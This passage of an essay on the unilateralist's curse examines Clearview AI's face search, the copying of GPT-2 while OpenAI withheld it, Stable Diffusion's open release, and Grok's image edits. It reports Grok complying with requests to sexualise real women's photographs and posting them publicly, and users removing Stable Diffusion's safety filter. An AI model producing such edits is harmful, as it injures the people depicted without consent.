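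Some suppliers, including Clearview and the Japanese company NEC, kept selling face recognition. Ton-That said that Clearview believed in responsible face recognition as a way to protect children and victims of fraud. Clearview reported 3,100 law enforcement users in 2021, up from 600 in January 2020, and investors valued it at nearly $109 million.

Most of Clearview's growth may have come before the larger firms withdrew, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was filling a market they had left. The client list stolen in February 2020 already named 2,200 agencies, although it may have counted trial users whom the company's own figure left out. Pixel Envy attributes the growth to police reading Hill's exposé as an advertisement.

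The firms that withdrew had also left little business for others to take. Microsoft said it wasn't selling face recognition to American police, and Amazon had few known police customers. Their software compared a face with pictures the customer supplied, so it was no substitute for Clearview's billions of scraped photos. Smith's warning may be right in general, but the events of June 2020 are only weak evidence for it. They do show that three of the largest technology companies could publicly refuse a market without persuading Clearview to reconsider.

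### What police gained, and what went wrong

The case that won over the Department of Homeland Security began with images of child abuse in an online account overseas. Investigators didn't know who the child or the abuser was. Clearview found the man's face in the background of an Instagram photo, which led them to a suspect in Las Vegas and to pictures of the child on his Facebook page. The department subscribed and later renewed for about a million dollars. People have also used Clearview to identify rioters who entered the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, according to Harvard.

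These successes are real but a poor guide to how often the tool helps, because Clearview selected many of them for its sales presentations. BuzzFeed News also found that the company had misrepresented its work to police departments across the country. Nobody has published a count of searches that produced no useful lead or identified the wrong person.

Most of the well-known wrongful arrests involved face search systems other than Clearview's. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters, and later Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after searches of government photos with another supplier's software. Hill told PBS that she had found one case that appeared to involve Clearview, in which police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for nearly a week in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. By late 2023, everyone known to have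 been wrongfully arrested after a face search was Black.

There may be more cases, because officers have used Clearview without telling suspects that a face match led to them, which makes errors hard to trace. A bad match leads to a wrongful arrest only if investigators also fail to check it. Woodruff was visibly pregnant when officers arrested her for a carjacking committed a month earlier by a woman who was not.

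### Fines, settlements and a larger database

European regulators fined Clearview for holding images of people's faces without consent. As of 2023, the company was contesting the rulings and had paid none of the fines. It stopped doing business in Europe, where several police forces had tried the app, but regulators hadn't managed to get their citizens' images removed from the database. The Netherlands imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in 2024. In *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), Vlačihová sees the case as a test of European privacy law and thinks the test is going badly.

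In October 2026 Clearview was still challenging a fine from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, arguing that its technology doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour. It also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

American law has constrained Clearview more in some states than in others. Illinois requires companies to get consent before using a person's face print, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law. Clearview argued that it had a free speech right to collect and share public information, much as Google does, but judges refused to dismiss the cases. In 2022 it settled with the ACLU by agreeing not to sell its database to private companies or individuals. California instead gives people the right to have their data deleted, and fewer than a thousand people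 used that right against Clearview in two years, Hill told EFF.

In March 2025, a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave members of a nationwide class action a 23% stake in Clearview. Lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million, but class members will receive money only if the company is sold, goes public or hands over a share of its revenue. Ton-That left the company's leadership around the same time.

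Clearview has continued to do business with American police. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has mainly used Clearview in a division that traditionally investigates trafficking and smuggling but whose agents have also taken part in deportation raids, according to EPIC's *Mother Jones* (2025). Police at Nashville's airport have used it since May 2020, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations months after it had begun using the service.

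The company is also testing a tool that, after a face match, searches the web for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. An officer would otherwise have to follow the links by hand.

### Have the large companies followed?

In 2023 Allyn reported a common prediction that the large companies would eventually release face search too, as they had released chatbots after ChatGPT. Smart glasses are the most likely product to include it, because the wearer can identify someone without raising a phone. Clearview had built a prototype for such glasses by 2020 but said it had no plans to release it. According to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*, two developers later connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to PimEyes, which brought up strangers' personal details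 on a phone within seconds.

Meta then came close to offering the feature itself. In June 2026 WIRED found code for a system called NameTag in the app for Meta's glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones. NameTag could turn a face seen by the camera into a biometric signature and compare it with profiles stored on the phone, without notifying the person, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). How many strangers it could name would have depended on whose profiles Meta put on the phone.

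Horne (2026) explained in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had been adding the feature's components since January, although the feature did not appear to be switched on. A Meta spokesman called the work "purely exploratory". Meta had moved from a demonstration in a conference room to code on customers' phones, but it removed the code a day after WIRED's report made it public.

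### Did Clearview misjudge the harm or want something else?

If Clearview were a case of the unilateralist's curse, its founders would have shared Google's aims and underestimated the danger. Their backers don't seem to have thought the danger small. David Scalzo of Kirenaga Partners told The New York Times that the technology "might lead to a dystopian future or something", but that nobody could ban it. He thought privacy was doomed anyway and that the app would help solve crimes. He may have estimated that Clearview would add little to the harm, but he didn't dispute what Schmidt feared.

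The difference in values is clearer. Schmidt worried about a ruler using face search against his own people, while Clearview's founders offered Hungary a tool for recognising a political opponent's associates. Critics consider ICE's use of Clearview to find immigrants harmful, but Johnson would have considered it a success. Better forecasts would not have resolved that disagreement. Google's executives would presumably share Schwartz's stated aim of protecting children, but they gave more weight to everyone else's anonymity.

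Clearview's founders could easily have known that Google had held back, because Schmidt had said so publicly. Hill's accounts describe them looking for customers and investors, and give no sign that they asked what had worried Google. By June 2020 they knew of their peers' objections, and Ton-That answered by stressing the technology's benefits.

Clearview's later conduct is the best evidence on this point, and it suggests that the company would have gone ahead even if it had shared Google's view of the risks. After the regulators' rulings and at least one apparent wrongful arrest, Clearview kept selling and expanded its database from three billion images to 60 billion. It gave up private customers and European police forces only when the law made them costly to keep.

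Besides any concern about harm, Google and Facebook had more to lose than Clearview. Facebook had already paid for one mistake with face recognition, and Google was under government supervision. Clearview was a start-up that had raised $7 million, and the people who sued it ended up accepting shares because it couldn't pay them much in cash. The law can also make a large company hold back from a use it has no objection to. Madison Square Garden's owner uses face recognition in New York to keep out lawyers whose firms are suing it, but not at its theatre in Chicago, where Illinois law would require their consent.

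Investigators have used Clearview's tool to solve serious crimes that they could not solve with older systems, as the company predicted, but governments have also found other uses for it, as Google warned. The stalking that critics feared has happened with the Russian app and PimEyes, both sold to the public. These harms were foreseen in 2011, six years before Clearview launched its product, so honest error is a poor explanation for the launch. Clearview's values and incentives explain its decision better, though the evidence doesn't settle how much each contributed. PimEyes's developers have said far less about their reasons, so it is hard to conclude more than that they found people willing to pay.

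## Why was GPT-2 copied while OpenAI was withholding it, and why did one copier stop?

The people who copied GPT-2 had far less to gain than Clearview's founders. They were students who meant to give their models away, and they argued that this would benefit everyone. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind a week later. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs.

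### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more that mostly made sense, which was new at the time. In OpenAI's best-known sample, the prompt described scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news story featuring an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, but it gave the unicorns four horns.

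On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 and released a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the lab feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It calls the decision an experiment and admits that OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew other researchers could build the same model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers more time to discuss the risks.

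In May OpenAI committed to publishing larger versions of GPT-2 in steps and assessing the effects after each one. It also began sharing the larger versions privately with research partners.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
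| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each version's writing. OpenAI said in its November announcement that the small gain in score between the last two versions made it more willing to publish the full model.

Fear of misuse was only one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-2. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane interviewed several people at OpenAI. A senior employee recalled people saying the model shouldn't come out before the November 2018 US midterm elections. But he also called withholding "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to improve quickly, and he thought researchers who waited five years to change their publishing habits would be too late.

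Competition with Google mattered too. In January 2019, OpenAI staff read a Google blog post that described "generating realistic, long articles" as one exciting use of a related model. They expected Google to publish its work in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the discussion before that happened.

### Was OpenAI right to withhold it?

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get attention. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had already published. It beat the previous record on one standard test of predicting text from Wikipedia by only 0.8 points, and a researcher joked on Twitter that the improvement must be what made it dangerous. Shevlane argues that a lab can hardly avoid this reaction, because a claim that a model is newly dangerous is also a claim to have made a breakthrough. Academics already felt that company labs took too much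 of the credit for advances in AI.

Hugh Zhang made a fuller case for publishing in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Zhang thought Photoshop did much less damage because everyone knows about it.

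According to this argument, publishing GPT-2 would teach people to be sceptical of what they read. But OpenAI was worried partly about the volume of fake posts, and sceptical readers would still have to sort through them. Zhang suggested that if OpenAI really thought the model dangerous, it should set a date soon for releasing it. The magazine also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which objected to the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

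In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop the methods behind models like GPT-2, tried to work out how much withholding could achieve. He estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month by renting ten servers for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, so another organisation would need at least a couple of months to catch up. He thought this delay was worth having, just as computer security researchers give people time to prepare before publishing the details of a flaw.

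However, Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign government's disinformation campaign, and a government could easily find the $100,000 needed to make a copy. The cost would stop small groups that wanted to study the model or build defences against it. Howard ended by saying that he didn't know whether OpenAI should publish.

### Leahy's plan to publish

Leahy began working on his copy in the spring of 2019, with no funding and no experience with this kind of model. He estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied most of the computing power for free, through a research programme that asked him for no formal qualifications. The final training run took about a week, on hardware more powerful than OpenAI had used.

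He had already published the largest GPT-2 model available to the public, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version. He said he would publish the full-sized copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

On 6 June Leahy set out his reasons in a long essay. A LessWrong post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which borrows the title of his later essay, collects the main passages and the reactions to them. Leahy disagreed with OpenAI about what the technology would do, and thought releasing it might push people to get better at dealing with misinformation. He also doubted that automatic detectors would solve the problem, because people who rely on a detector only move their trust from their own judgement to a machine.

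Leahy asked readers to change his mind and promised to say "oops" if they did. The LessWrong post described this as the way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. A commenter would have preferred Leahy to email OpenAI privately rather than issue a public ultimatum. But Buck Shlegeris, the researcher who eventually changed Leahy's mind, confirmed that he got in touch only because of the public announcement.

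### Why Leahy stopped

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu talked to him for about an hour. He learned that OpenAI had debated the decision much more than its blog post suggested. Clark also told him about possible dangers of the model and how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy became less sure of some of his arguments but still wasn't convinced that he should hold back.

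He then spoke to Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Leahy concluded that GPT-2 itself was not the main issue. Someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and researchers need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. Careers and market share can depend on being first, so if a lab that delays a release for safety checks is ridiculed and loses its lead, other labs will learn to skip the checks.

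On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not publish his copy, though he still stood by most of his first essay. His view of what GPT-2 would do had changed much less than his view of what publishing it would do. In the first essay he had weighed how people would use the model and react to it. He changed his plan after someone pointed out that he had left out the damage he would do by overriding another lab's decision. That damage would fall on everyone, so a well-meaning actor should count it when estimating the value of publishing.

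### How good was his copy?

Leahy's model turned out to be poor, so he gave up less than he had expected when he announced his plan. His *Addendum* (2019) compares the model's perplexity with GPT-2's on three collections of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The table also includes the best results from before GPT-2, as OpenAI listed them.

| Model | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
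|---|---|---|---|
| Best before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 99 | 46.54 |
| GPT-2, full size | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| Leahy's copy | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy did worse than the older models on all three. He had missed this at first because he made mistakes in testing, such as letting training text into the test data. He thought the copy was probably less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had published, but he suspected that someone could save computing time by starting from his model and improving it, and that its faults were easy to fix.

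The failure of Leahy's copy makes his reversal weaker evidence that argument can stop a release. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the failure must have embarrassed him, and that a principled refusal was the best way to protect his reputation. Leahy wrote that the failure had instead made him more inclined to publish, since most of the danger was gone, and that he held back mainly as a gesture of cooperation. Even if his account is right, nobody knows whether he would have withheld a model that worked and given up the attention it would have brought him.

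### Why Gokaslan and Cohen went ahead

The Brown students' copy did work. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe building it from the published code of Grover, a model that other researchers had made to study fake news. They kept most of Grover's settings but changed its training objective to match GPT-2's.

OpenAI had not released its training text, so they assembled their own version from the description in its paper. They gathered the web pages linked in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, extracted the text, and removed near-duplicates, Wikipedia articles and very short documents. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, as Howard had predicted, and Google again provided it. On most tests the model scored about as well as GPT-2. They published it in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version.

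Two master's students who had never worked on language models copied GPT-2. They argued mainly that withholding it could only work if it was hard to copy, and that since they had managed it, a very large number of other people could too. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help people defend themselves against machine-written text, because such models were the best tools for detecting it.

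Many people could have published a full-sized model, since copying GPT-2 was easy, but that doesn't show they would have. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, which came out the same month, reports conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet released a full-sized model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops AI models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and Grover's makers held back their larger versions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, trained its own text generator and published only a version about as big as OpenAI's second release. This restraint doesn't clearly show that the groups thought the model was dangerous, because some may have been protecting proprietary models or deferring to OpenAI.

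The argument about detection has held up better. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it published the full model in November, saying it wanted to make GPT-2's output easier to detect. Gokaslan and Cohen had released their copy less than three months earlier.

OpenAI also treated the two projects differently, perhaps by accident. Leahy heard from the lab almost at once, while Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to contact GPT-2's authors and failed. They were asking about technical details rather than whether to publish, but a reply would have given OpenAI a chance to make its case. The argument that changed Leahy's mind, about the precedent he would set, might not have worked on them, because they were trying to show that the policy rested on a mistake about how hard GPT-2 was to build.

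### What happened after the full release

By November 2019, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no working code or actual cases. They admitted they couldn't know about every threat.

OpenAI's research partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that GPT-2 could be misused. They trained it further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the lab considered too low to rely on alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

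Jack Clark, who had spoken to Leahy on OpenAI's behalf and later moved to Anthropic, looked back at the decision to withhold GPT-2 in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2024). He found that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models so far had been producing low-grade content for money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He attributed part of the error to imagining what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Few groups had OpenAI's skills, and misuse became common only when the tools became very easy to use.

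Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because researchers saw OpenAI break with the custom of publishing everything and wanted to prove the company wrong. If Clark is right, OpenAI's restraint increased the reward for going first, much as a company that leaves a market creates an opening for its rivals, except that the copiers stood to gain attention rather than sales. But this is only a guess, and some researchers would have built models of this size anyway, as OpenAI had expected Google to do.

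OpenAI could not have kept the capability scarce for long either. Clark calculates that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the 2024 cost at around $20.

### Leahy and the copying of GPT-3

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the much larger model that followed in 2020, but let outside developers use it through a programming interface. Leahy then co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to build an open equivalent. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* describes their plan to train GPT-Neo, a model of about the same size and ability as GPT-3, then make a smaller version that would be easier to run. The group later published several models, including GPT-J in 2021, though these were much smaller than GPT-3.

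EleutherAI's members argued that people outside the large companies needed access to such models to study their safety. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* introduces Leahy as one of EleutherAI's principals and lists AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, among his greatest interests.

His help in copying GPT-3 is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns. One difference is that OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, so it had a commercial as well as a safety reason to keep the weights. Another is that OpenAI had described the delay in releasing GPT-2 as temporary, whereas GPT-3's weights had no release date.

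Leahy has since moved towards restraint on a larger scale. A December 2025 listing on ivy.fm, *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, links him to ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Wanting people to have access to GPT-3 is consistent with wanting nobody to build superintelligence, because the possible harms are so different.

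### How well does the curse explain it?

GPT-2 fits the curse better than Clearview does, mainly because the copiers and OpenAI had similar goals. All worried about fake text and wanted society to cope with it, but they disagreed about whether publishing the model would help. Values played some part, since many academics regard open publication as important in itself, and a successful copy could help a student's career. But neither copier planned to sell anything, and both gave reasons that better information could have changed.

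They also knew that OpenAI had held back, and they responded to its reasons. Leahy did this most thoroughly, inviting objections before he acted. Gokaslan and Cohen addressed whether withholding could work and how publishing would help detection, but said less about the precedent they would set. OpenAI held back largely because it was concerned about harm, both from GPT-2 and from later models, though it also wanted to shape the debate before Google did.

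Leahy stopped once he accepted his peers' view of what publishing would do, which makes it unusually clear that he was willing to act on their estimate. It is harder to say whether Gokaslan and Cohen would have stopped if they had expected their model to do serious harm. They thought many others could build the same model, so they might have gone ahead anyway.

The outcome of this case is the part that fits the curse least well. Gokaslan and Cohen don't seem to have underestimated the harm, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of any in the months after OpenGPT-2 appeared. Judging by Clark's account, OpenAI had overestimated the danger from GPT-2, and the two students were closer to the truth. Their release may still have made it harder for later developers to ask their peers to wait. That was the harm that had persuaded Leahy to stop, but nobody has measured it.

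## Why did Stability AI, and later xAI, allow image generation that others restricted?

Misuse of GPT-2 was slow to appear, but according to ActuIA, people used a leaked copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make nude pictures of celebrities even before the London start-up Stability AI officially released it in August 2022. At the time, OpenAI was limiting access to a similar model, and Google was refusing to release another. More than three years later, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let users of its chatbot Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures, which its main rivals prohibited.

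### What OpenAI and Google held back

In spring 2022, OpenAI offered DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced in May that up to 1,000 people a week could join from a waiting list, and said that the first users had helped improve its filters. Parmy Olson noted in a Bloomberg column carried by the Taipei Times (2022) that DALL-E 2 would not depict specific people or politically sensitive subjects such as Ukraine. OpenAI later said it had needed "an iterative deployment approach" to learn how people used and misused the system.

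Google described its model, Imagen, in a paper but gave the public no way to use it. In Google's tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. Google Research cited "potential risks of misuse" and said it would look for a way to let outsiders examine the model without giving them unrestricted access. It was also concerned about training on huge, poorly checked collections of pictures from the web.

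Both companies also had business reasons for restraint. Olson thought most large technology companies cared as much about intellectual property as about public safety. OpenAI was about to charge for DALL-E 2, and publishing the weights would have given its product away.

### Why Stable Diffusion ran on a home computer

A diffusion model learns by removing random noise that its developers have added to pictures. To draw something new, it starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text. Doing this for every pixel takes a lot of computing power. Stable Diffusion instead works on a compressed version of the picture, and a second network expands the result. A 512-by-512-pixel picture consists of 786,432 numbers, while the compressed version has 16,384, or 48 times fewer.

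Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. It therefore fit on a good gaming graphics card, where it generated an image in a few seconds.

Stability provided a cluster of 4,000 processors for the project but did not invent the method. Patrick Esser of Runway, which makes video-editing tools, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the project, building on their own earlier research. LAION, a non-profit, supplied the training images, and EleutherAI, the group that had set out to copy GPT-3, also took part.

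Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also credits insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen. The companies that made those models had withheld them but helped Stability AI catch up by publishing papers about them. OpenAI had even released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and LAION's collaborators used a model based on CLIP to select the most attractive training pictures.

Stability did release the model in stages, but faster than OpenAI had released GPT-2, which took nine months. More than 10,000 testers had been making 1.7 million pictures a day when Stability offered the weights to researchers on 10 August. It published them for everyone on 22 August.

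### Why the filter could not bind users

Stable Diffusion came with a safety classifier, a filter that blocked sexual images. Stability told users that they could easily adjust it, and Olson reported that they could remove it. As with any open-weight model, the developer could not stop them. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, but this was unlikely to deter anyone who intended to break the law.

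Stability was stricter on its own servers. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that DreamStudio, Stability's website where people could use the same model for a fee, blocked prompts for sexual and violent pictures. So the company evidently saw some reason to prevent these pictures, whether concern about harm or about its own liability, but didn't think that reason strong enough to withhold the weights.

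### Emad Mostaque's case for release

Emad Mostaque, the former hedge fund manager who founded and ran Stability, told Olson that he was more concerned with ensuring public access to AI than with the harm his software could do, and that control should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He also told Mercury that he didn't want large companies alone to control the technology. His disagreement with OpenAI was partly about values, since someone could accept OpenAI's forecast of misuse and still object to OpenAI deciding who got the model.

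But Mostaque also disputed the forecast. He expected 99% of users to have good intentions, and thought that the hundreds of thousands of developers working with the model would build defences against the rest. He called many AI specialists paternalistic for not trusting society. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he predicted that "as billions use this tech harms will be negated".

Even if his 1% figure was right, the harm could be large. DreamStudio had more than a million registered users by October 2022, so 1% would be more than 10,000 people, each able to make as many pictures as they liked.

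Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, accepted that releasing the model would cause some harm. "A percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity," he said. He thought fake pictures would inevitably become more common with or without Stability, and that people would adapt by no longer treating pictures as proof. Hugh Zhang had made a similar argument for publishing GPT-2, using Photoshop as his example.

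That argument is about deception, and it is much weaker for sexual pictures. Knowing that a picture is fake keeps viewers from being fooled but does little for the person in it, whose classmates or colleagues may pass it around because they enjoy it. In his published remarks from August 2022, Mostaque said a lot about trust in images and little about this kind of harm.

Before releasing the model, Mostaque consulted several thousand developers and supporters, who discussed on the chat service Discord when it would be safe to release it. Someone following the principle of conformity would do something like this, but these people had gathered because they wanted the model. As far as his account shows, they did not include the firms that had decided against release.

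### What Stability stood to gain

Stability badly needed money that summer. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) report in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* that the company was behind on its cloud computing bills and that its founder sought cash from family, friends and "anybody who would listen to him". Smaller investors had valued it at $100 million.

About ten days after testing began, Coatue, a New York hedge fund, wrote to Mostaque, remarking on how few AI developers were truly open. In his pitch to investors, Mostaque called Stability the "only competitor" to image models like DALL-E 2. On 19 September, four weeks after the public release, Stability closed a $101 million deal that valued it at $1 billion, compared with a median of $12 million for start-ups at that stage.

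A Stability representative told Innovation Origins that there was "great interest" from investors after the open release. Investors wanted an open alternative, and Stability had hardly any competition because the larger companies had held back. This is good evidence that their restraint left a gap in the market, although Stability mainly sold shares in the company.

Money probably wasn't why Stability first adopted the policy. The company had already paid for open projects, including LAION's dataset, before Coatue made its offer. Mostaque also denied to Sifted that he was under commercial pressure, and described a plan to give away the core model and charge for services. But openness suited both his principles and his fundraising, so the release doesn't show what he would have done if it had cost the company money.

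The investment was also in tension with Mostaque's promise of independence. In August he had said that nobody except Stability's 75 employees had voting rights and no big funds had control. By the autumn a Coatue partner was on the board, although Mostaque kept a majority of the votes. The company struggled to earn money from models it gave away, and he resigned in March 2024.

### Did OpenAI loosen its restrictions?

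OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in late September 2022, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the change to lessons from real use, more robust filters and new ways to detect misuse. By then more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2 to make over two million pictures a day.

VentureBeat placed the announcement in the context of competition from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, an image generator that had opened to the public in July. Competition may have affected the date, but OpenAI had been admitting more users since May and would presumably have dropped the waitlist eventually. After Stability's release, OpenAI made DALL-E 2 easier to access but did not adopt Stability's policy. It kept its filters and did not publish the weights.

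### What people built with the open model

Willison recorded that within six days of the model's release, someone had turned a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* into a rough 3D animation, and someone else had published instructions for running the model on an Apple laptop. Stability AI (2022) reported that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed it by October.

The newsletter essay *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* argued that adding the model to drawing tools, as developers were doing, would help people who have ideas for pictures but can't draw. Researchers without large budgets could now examine the inner workings of a modern image generator rather than just send it requests through a company's website. Runway was soon adapting the model to edit video.

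Download counts show that people wanted the model but don't measure how much it helped them. Some artists thought it had harmed them, and in January 2023 a group of them sued Stability and other companies, claiming that the developers had copied billions of works without consent. Artists could also make pictures with DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, so the benefit of Stability's decision is only what openness added.

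### Abuse imagery since 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed, first noticed AI-made examples in spring 2023, about eight months after Stable Diffusion's release. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

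Offenders also began making far more videos, which the total does not show. The 14% rise implies a total of about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all still images. In 2025, the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while the number of still images fell by about a third. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that still images then rose again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

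| Period | AI-made images | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not given |

These counts cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where the analysts looked. AI-made material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF handles, but it tends to be more extreme. 65% of the AI-made videos in 2025 fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

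The children in these pictures are often real. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that offenders train models further on photographs of past abuse, which victimises the survivors again. It adds that offenders need little skill or money to make a model depict a particular child. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images the IWF assessed in 2025.

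Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that the figures include pictures altered without AI.

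The IWF's figures do not show which models made the material, and in 2026 offenders can choose among many. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory came closer to linking it to Stable Diffusion. In June 2023 they estimated that realistic AI-made pictures were under 1% of the abuse imagery in a small sample from online communities, but they expected the share to grow. That December they reported finding more than 3,200 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, the web collection that Stable Diffusion's developers had used as a source of training pictures. They recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, released two months after the first public version, unless those models had safeguards.

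Google cited unchecked web images as a problem when it withheld Imagen. The Stanford finding suggests that Stability and its partners, who presented the openness of their dataset as an achievement, should have given this concern more weight.

### Stability's change of course

Only three months after the public release of Stable Diffusion, Stability itself restricted sexual content. It removed sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which is harder for users to undo than a filter. Fortune (2022) reported that when users complained that November, Mostaque told them the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. An image generator can combine things it has learned separately, so a model that can draw both children and pornography can also draw sexual pictures of children.

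Mostaque could have given the same explanation in August, so the company either had not thought the problem through then or later changed its mind about how much it mattered. Both possibilities are closer to an error of judgement than to a settled willingness to accept the harm, although fear of the law may have contributed to the change. The correction applied only to the new version, and Stability could not recall the old one.

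### Grok and photographs of real people

xAI controlled its image generator throughout, because Grok's pictures came from the company's own servers. It had already marketed Grok's text models as less restricted than other chatbots. In August 2025 it added a setting called "spicy" to its picture and video generator, and The Verge soon reported that the tool had made topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift.

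In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI owned, began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly, where the woman and her followers could see it. OpenAI and Google prohibited sexualised edits of people without their consent. WIRED had reported that month that some users were still getting bikini pictures from ChatGPT and Gemini, but neither tool automatically published them under the victim's post.

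The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok made about three million sexualised pictures in the eleven days from 29 December, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The researchers could see the pictures but not the requests behind them, so they couldn't tell how many were edits of real photographs or whether the people in them had agreed. Even if only a small fraction were edits made without consent, Grok was producing such edits far faster than any human moderator could review them.

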